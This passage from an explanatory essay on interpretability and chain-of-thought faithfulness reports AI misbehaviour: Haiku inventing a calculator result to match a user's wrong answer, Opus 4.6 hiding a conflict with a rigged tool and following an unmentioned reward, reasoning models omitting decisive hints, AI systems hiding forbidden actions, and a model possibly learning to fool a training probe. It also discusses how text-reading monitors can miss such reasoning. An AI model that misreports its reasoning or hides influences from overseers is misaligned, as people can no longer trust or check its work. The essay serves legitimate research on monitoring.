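Intervention tests give the graphs moderate support. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest, so those tests confirm the outline of a mechanism better than its details.

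Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### When the model's account differs from the graph

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95, and the graph shows it working along separate paths at once. One path handles the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the answer as roughly 92. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

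Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found similar shortcuts by studying individual neurons.

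When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes the method taught in schools: it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Every step is correct, but the graph contains no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Like the written argument in the bridge run that followed the note, Haiku's explanation supports the answer but didn't produce it.

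In their other case, the written step came before the answer. A user asks Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku, which had no calculator, writes that a calculator gives cos(23423) = 0.8, so the answer is 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the 5 in the problem. The model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the suggested answer. Suppressing the relevant features in the original model had the effects expected under this explanation. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3.

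Lindsey and colleagues compared this with two other problems. Without the suggested answer, Haiku still wrote a value for the cosine. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though an error term hid part of the model's processing. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead of a cosine, the graph showed the model using the fact that the square root of 64 is 8. The written steps look equally confident in all three cases, and only the graphs show whether the model calculated, guessed or worked backwards.

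The written 0.8 may well have influenced the final 4, because the model reads its own text. So the trace's main fault is that it leaves out the user's suggestion, which determined the 0.8. These cases prove that such omissions happen in at least one model, but behavioural tests of written reasoning are better at measuring how often.

### Translating activations into text

Specialists need a long time to interpret an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the output of such tools is complicated. Newer tools instead use language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

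One approach is to train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers have to train it on questions they can already answer, such as whether the other model's instructions contained a certain rule. The oracle then has to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that does not need known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation (a long list of numbers from one layer at one token) and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original numbers from the description alone. If the prediction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

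Both networks first practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because untrained verbalizers produce nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

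If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The practice stage usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require a description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran separate tests. In five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as an occupation the text implied for the user, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read only the prompt would probably have scored well on all five, so these tests don't show that the tool reveals anything a reader of the prompt would miss.

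They also checked whether the two networks had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions also invent content. The tool wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. False claims were common, and training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

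These checks can verify claims about the prompt, which anyone can read, but not claims about the model's reasoning. If the tool reported that the bridge system was relying on the closure note, an auditor could confirm that the note existed but not that the system had relied on it.

Researchers can edit the description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on a request for a random odd number. The instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number. It didn't mention the reward, but the tool's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and applied the matching change to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or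 "house" only about half the time.

In the most useful case for traceability, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In a log of that run, the tool call would appear just before the answer, so a reader would naturally assume that the answer came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed that it relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. Because the descriptions can include invented content, it is probably best to use them to find a hypothesis quickly and then test it with a slower method like the attribution graph.

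Simpler tools produce lists of words instead of sentences. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate values the model uses in its reasoning.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

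The main reason is that developers already need such tools. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context led to its decision. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

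Another reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, while translating activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

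This makes sense for catching misbehaviour, but it leaves less effort for research that could produce a full trace. An attribution graph is meant to show each step from prompt to answer, while a text description covers one activation at a time. A monitor might learn from the description that the bridge system was relying on the note, but not how the note led to the refusal.

### Whether people can understand networks at all

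Complete explanations may be hard to get because the tools are immature, or because much of what networks do is beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second possibility the problem of *alien concepts*, which are concepts that a network relies on but that no explanation could convey to a human.

They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, given enough time and good explanations; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. They consider some version of this necessary for the field to succeed, but they give no argument that it is true and invite others to prove or refute it.

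A sceptic can add that the tools are partly built on assumptions about what they are meant to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that methods based on sparse features rely on the assumption that a network's concepts are rarely active and combine by simple addition. Such a method will produce a list of sparse features even if the network isn't organised that way, and people are good at finding labels for whatever features it lists.

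The intervention experiments are a partial answer. If researchers had only projected the label "Texas" onto meaningless numbers, replacing it with "California" would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". The result is good evidence that this computation has understandable structure. That evidence doesn't extend to the three-quarters of prompts for which the graphs gave no satisfying account. Those failures could be due to either poor tools or alien concepts.

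Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a much more optimistic reply in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. This had seemed arbitrary, but he concludes that the neuron detects a V shape the two share. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer seemed interpretable at first, but he found that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. He now thinks researchers can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

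*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step towards explaining how billions of connections produce an answer.

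Traceability needs less than either form of the principle. To trace the bridge decision, people must understand only the steps behind that one answer, and those steps probably involve familiar concepts such as weights, ratings and rust. Alien concepts are a greater threat to traceability where a model outperforms human experts and nobody can explain how.

### From mechanisms to grounds

If researchers had a complete and correct graph for each run of the bridge system, they could tell the two runs apart, which they could not do from any log. The refusal would depend on features for the 37.4-tonne limit in the first graph and on features for the note in the second. Suppressing the features for the note would reverse the answer only in the second run.

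But the graph shows which features influenced the answer, not whether they are good reasons for it. If a model had wrongly learned that blue paint weakens steel, a "blue paint" feature would make "yes" less likely, just as a "corrosion" feature does. Someone would have to consult the manual or an engineer to tell the good reason from the bad one.

The graph may not show where the rule came from, either. In Toulmin's terms, the active features correspond roughly to data, and the connections between them to warrants. The prompt about Dallas doesn't include the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. That fact is in the model's weights, and the graph shows the model using it but not which training text it came from.

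In the bridge case, the path from "corrosion" to the refusal might run through the tokens "15%" in the manual, and a reader could then look up that page. Or it might run directly from "corrosion" to "no", because the model had learned in training that rusty bridges are dangerous. The model would refuse the 40-tonne truck either way, but with the second mechanism it might also refuse the 30-tonne one. A reader could see from the graph which mechanism the model used, and if it was the second, the trace would have to end in "learned in training".

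A model's internals sometimes offer a clue about its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions showed the model representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples by searching the training data.

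Feature labels can also be wrong. A feature labelled "corrosion" might respond to any brown patch, including harmless dirt. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled features when they relied on example texts, even for simple addition, where they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually detected a 6 and a 9 in the last digits.

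### Describing a network in terms of reasons

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems more the way people describe each other, in terms of propositional attitudes such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. A central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time.

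A thought log for the bridge system might include "believes that the girders are corroded" and "believes that the limit is 37.4 tonnes". These entries are more useful for checking support than a feature labelled "corrosion", which is only more or less active, because a reader can ask whether a belief is true and whether it is a good reason for the next one. The log would also have to record which beliefs led to which, since in the run that followed the note, the system might represent the correct limit too, without using it.

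Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, take up Chalmers's proposal, which he himself describes as highly nontrivial. They treat each neuron as a reason that counts for or against various propositions. To measure how strongly, they run the network on a sample of situations and record the neuron's activation in each. They then treat the activations as evidence that changes the probability of each situation, multiplying it by *e* to the power of the activation and rescaling so that the total is 1. The strength of the neuron as a reason for a proposition is

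strength = ½ × ln(odds of the proposition afterwards ÷ odds before)

For example, a neuron might have activations of 2 and 1 on two photographs of corroded girders, and 0 on each of two photographs of sound ones. If the four photographs are equally likely, the odds of corrosion start at 1 to 1 and become (*e*² + *e*¹) ÷ (*e*⁰ + *e*⁰), or about 5 to 1. The strength is ½ × ln 5.05, or about 0.81, so the neuron counts in favour of "the girders are corroded". A negative strength would mean that it counted against that claim.

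One neuron can be a reason for several propositions, so the method can describe neurons that respond to more than one thing. It also adds up the activations of several neurons and treats them as a single reason. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't require training a second network.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested it on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it. They showed the network images of that digit and pushed those neurons' activations in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's reading every time. Making the network read other images as a particular digit was harder. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

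This comes closer than an attribution graph to covering both halves of traceability. The interventions test influence, and the strengths measure a kind of support, because they depend on how well a neuron's activity matches the truth across the sample. But this makes the strengths depend on the choice of sample. If every closure note in the sample referred to the right bridge, a neuron that responded to such notes would count strongly in favour of refusing trucks. An auditor could not tell from the neuron's strength that one note outside the sample referred to a different bridge with a similar name.

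## Training networks whose internals are traceable

Using attribution graphs, Anthropic's researchers found a satisfying explanation of the network's behaviour on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One possible reason is that the network was not trained to be understandable. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, however the network computes them. Some researchers want to make traceability a constraint on training, because it may never be possible to explain an unconstrained network afterwards.

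### The case against explaining networks afterwards

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argued that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model, and that nobody would need the original if the two matched in every case. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

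Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than three if–then rules about age, sex and previous offences. She reasoned that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand. This argument is convincing for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age. The text given to a language model has no labelled column for a concept such as corrosion, so developers have to find a way to build a labelled variable for it into the model.

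The most ambitious attempt comes from Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, the company's founder, Adebayo (2024), compares explaining ordinary models afterwards to reading tea leaves. When he randomised the last layer of an image classifier, destroying that part of the network, fifteen methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered to the classifier's output still produced plausible highlights. He also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into readable features, do no better on several tests than versions with random features.

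*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), uses Rudin's point about multiple models in a different way. If equally good networks can work differently inside, even a perfect explanation describes only the network that one training run happened to produce.

This is strong evidence against some popular tools, but it doesn't show that every attempt to explain a model after training will fail. For example, the experiment that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" confirmed an explanation of an ordinary model. Auditors also usually have one model to explain, so it matters little that another training run would have produced a different model.

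### How a concept bottleneck works

The standard way to build named concepts into a network is the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. Training penalises errors in both the concept estimates and the answer, so somebody has to label the training examples with the concepts they contain.

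Suppose a network rates the danger of a girder from a photograph, and its last step is

danger = 3 × corrosion + 4 × cracks − 1 × fresh paint

For one photograph, the network estimates corrosion at 0.9, cracks at 0.1 and fresh paint at 0.5. The danger is 2.7 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.6, mostly because of corrosion. An engineer who recognises the brown patches as mud can set corrosion to 0, which lowers the danger to −0.1. The photograph affects the result only through the three estimates.

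### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. The company first needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages, and Guide Labs grouped and filtered these tags into more than 33,000 named concepts. The concepts range from broad subjects to fine details and include style, such as a formal tone. A smaller model then labelled the rest of the training text.

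Steerling's main network is a transformer that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Like other transformers, it produces a long list of numbers at each position, from which a final layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Guide Labs inserted a concept module just before this final layer. The module splits the list of numbers into three parts:

- 33,732 named concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned direction that favours some tokens over others
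- 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model develops during training without labels
- a remainder, which is whatever the concepts fail to capture

The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits in the same way:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

If "corrosion" has an activation of 0.8 and its direction favours the token "no" with a strength of 2.5, it contributes 2.0 to the score for "no". In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

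*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a stricter version with no remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The released model allows a remainder. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) translates the design into a few lines of code, which subtract the concepts from the network's numbers to get the remainder and then add them back. Unless someone edits a concept, the final layer therefore receives exactly the numbers it would have received without the module. The module splits the prediction into parts due to the concepts and the remainder, but does not restrict it. This split is informative only because training pushes the named concepts to match their labels and the remainder to shrink.

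To measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, Madsen and colleagues compare the sizes of the three parts, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) ÷ (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

On text the model didn't see in training, the average share was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, leaving 12.4% and 10.7% to the remainder. But these shares combine named and discovered concepts, so the share for named concepts alone could be much lower. Discovered concepts get names only if someone examines them after training, which is the kind of explanation Guide Labs set out to avoid.

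Even a small remainder can decide an answer, as in this invented case:

| Part | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Discovered concepts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Concepts make up 90% of the score for "no". Without the remainder, though, "yes" would win by 4.7 to 4.5.

### Tracing to the prompt and the training data

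Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data.

To trace an output to the prompt, Guide Labs moves each prompt token in small steps from a mask symbol to the actual word and adds up how the output responds. This suits Steerling because it was trained to treat a mask as missing information, whereas ordinary language models usually have no mask symbol. But the training covered only the mask and the actual word, not the blends in between, so an auditor should still check a word's high score by masking the word and running the model again.

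Guide Labs' system searches for training passages that resemble an output, but a passage could closely resemble an output without having affected it. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) refers to specific training documents that "shaped" an output, though Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the retrieved passages influenced it.

### The cost in capability

Steerling performs better than some older models of its size and much worse than others.

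| Model | Base version, average of seven tests (%) | Instruction-trained version, average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **33.6** |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the base version is within about 10% of the other models' average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The instruction-trained version is about 26% below the average of the models it was compared with. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

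A fairer test compares the same network with and without the concept module. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes and called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small loss of performance that doesn't increase with model size. Madsen and colleagues reached the same conclusion across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. But the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest models and only 4% in Steerling, which distorts the trend. The trend predicted Steerling's error on unseen text fairly well (2.61, compared with the actual 2.72), but that doesn't show how an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would have performed.

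Forcing everything through concepts reduces performance more. When Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the remainder, it scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which guessing would give 25%. Removing the remainder from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several tests, so the remainder may matter more during training than afterwards. Guide Labs kept it, which is sensible if few people would use a traceable model without it.

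All the models in the table are far weaker than today's leading ones, and that gap is much larger than any gap between the models in the table. In August 2026, Barbiero called Steerling the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. Adding it therefore seems practical, but a fixed list of concepts may not be able to describe what such a model has learned.

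### Hidden information and misleading labels

Named concepts are useful for tracing only if each one carries the information its name suggests and nothing else. Researchers call any extra information leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concepts' contributions would still add up to the model's output, and switching off "sports" would still have the predicted effect, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the output.

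Ordinary training encourages leakage because extra information in a concept can help the model predict text. The bridge system might learn to raise "corrosion" slightly whenever its memory contains a closure note. The breakdown of its refusal would then attribute the note's influence to corrosion.

Guide Labs tries to prevent this by replacing the model's own estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels during part of training, so that the final layer can't learn to rely on hidden information in the estimates. To check the result, an AI judge compares each concept's name with the tokens the concept promotes most and rates the match from 1 to 5. In experiments with smaller models, phasing out the correct labels entirely cut the average rating from about 3.7 to 2.6. The finished base model, whose training phased out the labels only in the second stage, scored 3.77.

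The training also penalises overlap between named and discovered concepts, but the measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. Neither measure directly tests whether a concept like "sports" also carries hidden information about something else, such as gender, so the amount of leakage in Steerling remains unclear.

The labels may also be wrong in simpler ways. In a blind study, people rated the names in Guide Labs' library higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). But the raters compared each name with words typical of the passages carrying that label, so the study tested whether the library makes sense to people, not whether Steerling uses the concepts as their names suggest.

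A better test is to boost a concept and see what the model writes. An early version of Steerling did poorly because many of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs boosted them. After extra training for this purpose, boosting a concept scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, about the same as the 1.16 that the earlier version scored when the concept was described in the prompt. Suppressing concepts may work better. Adebayo reports that it cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%.

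Outside tests are scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) edited Steerling's concept activations and tried other methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concluded that these methods could not correct the models' errors despite near-perfect internal representations. It describes Steerling's concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built the concept library from general web text, academic papers and code. Editing those concepts may therefore have been a poor way to fix errors in medical answers.

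A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises a more basic worry, that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions. The design partly addresses this, because the concepts are terms in the sum that gives each token its score. Halving a concept's activation while leaving the other parts unchanged halves its contribution. But this holds only for the last step. About 96% of Steerling's parameters lie outside the concept module, mostly in the network that determines which concepts are active, and that network is as hard to read as any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not made the whole model understandable.

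### Networks with very few connections

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to make the main network itself easier to read. They trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models), so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of network parts that could still do the task when the other parts were replaced with their average activations. Among models with similar overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

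One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. People can inspect every connection in a circuit this small and cut connections to confirm that the behaviour depends on them.

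Zero weights also help researchers rule out omission, which is the hardest fault to exclude in a trace. If no chain of nonzero weights connects a feature to the answer, that feature can't have influenced it. In an ordinary network, almost everything is connected to almost everything else, so researchers have to measure which connections matter.

Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling, by comparison, has hundreds of times that many parameters. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that people could study the ordinary model through the sparse one, but those results were preliminary.

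### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire, another company that sells interpretability work, wants to guide training without fixing a list of concepts in advance, an approach it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model training on text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Normally the model would learn both the arithmetic and the voice. Goodfire uses interpretability tools to split the change that training would make into labelled parts, so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and reject the voice.

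Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire's principle is therefore to avoid working against training, and the company says other algorithms can make the selection last. Its warning also applies to concept bottlenecks, because leakage lets a network get around the constraint.

Goodfire also reports using a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to reward a model for avoiding made-up facts. A model trained this way might learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more accurate. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and says the probe could still detect made-up facts in the trained model afterwards. This is encouraging, but Goodfire describes its current techniques as suited to relatively simple behaviours. It also accepts that tools used in training may no longer provide an independent check, and suggests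 reserving other tools for testing.

Intentional design wouldn't produce a trace of any particular answer, but it might remove some bad reasons before they could affect an answer. For instance, it might stop the bridge system from learning that blue paint weakens steel.

### Named concepts and supported steps

Concept modules and sparse weights meet different parts of the five conditions for a full trace.

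| Condition | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| The trace omits nothing that mattered | Gives the size of the remainder but not its contents | Nearly met, for simple tasks in small models |
| Its steps influenced the conclusion | Met for the last step only | Met for the same simple tasks |
| Each step has support | Not met | Not met; a person has to judge each step |
| The chain ends in identified grounds | Identifies prompt tokens approximately, and training passages only by resemblance | Identifies prompt tokens, but not where learned rules came from |
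| Someone else can check it | Largely met, since the model is public | Met where the circuit is small enough to read |

Support is the largest gap for Steerling. Its breakdown of the bridge decision might show that "corrosion" contributed 2.0 to the refusal and "weight limits" contributed 1.8. Both are relevant topics, but a topic can't be true or false. "Corrosion" might be active because the photo log shows rust or because the log rules it out.

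A sum of contributions also doesn't show that the rating, the corrosion and the 15% rule lead to the refusal only in combination. Steerling would have to combine them in its main network, before the concept module, where the reader can't see the step. To show a chain of supported steps, a network would need concepts that stand for whole statements, such as "the limit is 37.4 tonnes", at each stage of the calculation.

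## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

No one has yet built a capable network whose internal steps stand for whole statements, so most people who want to follow a leading model's reasoning have to read its chain of thought. The chain can serve as a trace only if the model used it to reach the answer. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, and their results can look contradictory, mostly because the experiments test different things. In some experiments, one planted sentence changes almost every answer, while in others much of the text could be removed without changing the answer.

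### How the experiments work

One test checks the written reasoning for omissions, as Sun and colleagues did with the professor's hint. Researchers add a hint to a question and, if the model's answer changes to match it, check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The bridge system would fail this test if adding the old note changed its answer for a 30-tonne truck from "yes" to "no" while its chain of thought discussed only tonnages. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the text affected the answer.

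A second design tests whether the written reasoning influences the answer. Researchers keep the question the same, change the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake or inserting a sentence, and let the model continue to an answer. Suppose they change the written limit for the bridge from 37.4 tonnes to 42.4. If the model now lets the 40-tonne truck cross, it used that number. If it still refuses, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or may have corrected the mistake using the documents.

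The third design measures how much each step changes the chance of a particular answer. Researchers restart the model many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and count how often it reaches that answer:

advantage of a step = chance of the answer after the step − chance before it

The answer can be either the correct one or the one the model originally gave. The model's original answer is better for tracing, since a trace has to explain wrong answers too.

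A step can have an advantage of zero and still be necessary. If the bridge system always multiplies 44 by 0.85 sooner or later, the chance that it will refuse the 40-tonne truck is already close to 100% before it writes the multiplication. The advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of an outcome, so a step the system reliably takes has an advantage close to zero.

### Hints that go unmentioned

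In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with biased prompts. In one test they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and in another they suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

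Those models wrote out reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude disclosed the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints involving misconduct, the rates were 20% and 29%.

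Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than chains that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that this kind of training rewards faithful reasoning at all, according to the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

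These rates are good evidence that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, and so fail the first condition for a full trace. We can't infer much from them about how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers chose the hints and all of them were easy to use. A model given a hint that the answer is B, for example, can answer B without writing out any reasoning.

### Answers that settle early

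Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, were among the first to edit the written reasoning. They cut it short, added mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. The effect depended heavily on the task. On a set of algebra problems, the answer with reasoning differed from the answer without it more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of mostly factual questions. On most tasks, larger models relied on the text less than smaller ones.

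In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They used this to record the answer a model would have given at every stage, starting before the first sentence. They tested five small open models, one of them at two levels of effort, on four kinds of task.

| Task | Answer never changed (range across models) | Tokens that Qwen3-4B wrote after its last change of answer |
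|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50.3–67.9% | 555 (36% of its reasoning) |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 8.0–31.2% | 847 (43%) |
| Writing a search query | 53.5–88.4% | 148 (65%) |
| Choosing a tool | 87.3–99.0% | 647 (41%) |

Averaged over the tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages depend mostly on which tasks were included, because the models almost always pick the tool they would have picked without reasoning but usually change their answer at least once when solving a maths problem.

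Much of the text after the answer last changed could be cut. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise when the answer had settled, and stopped the model there. This saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On maths, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. On harder tests, including competition maths and graduate-level science, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the answer last changed.

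This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Text written after the answer has settled may be explanation, but it may also be checking. If the bridge system works out 37.4 tonnes, concludes "no" and then repeats the multiplication, the repeat changes nothing because it finds no mistake, but it could have changed the answer if there had been one. The intermediate answers were also unstable. On multiple-choice and maths questions, the models typically switched to another answer for a sentence or two and then back, one to six times per problem, so the answer a model gives when interrupted is only a rough guide to what it would have concluded.

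### Planted reasoning

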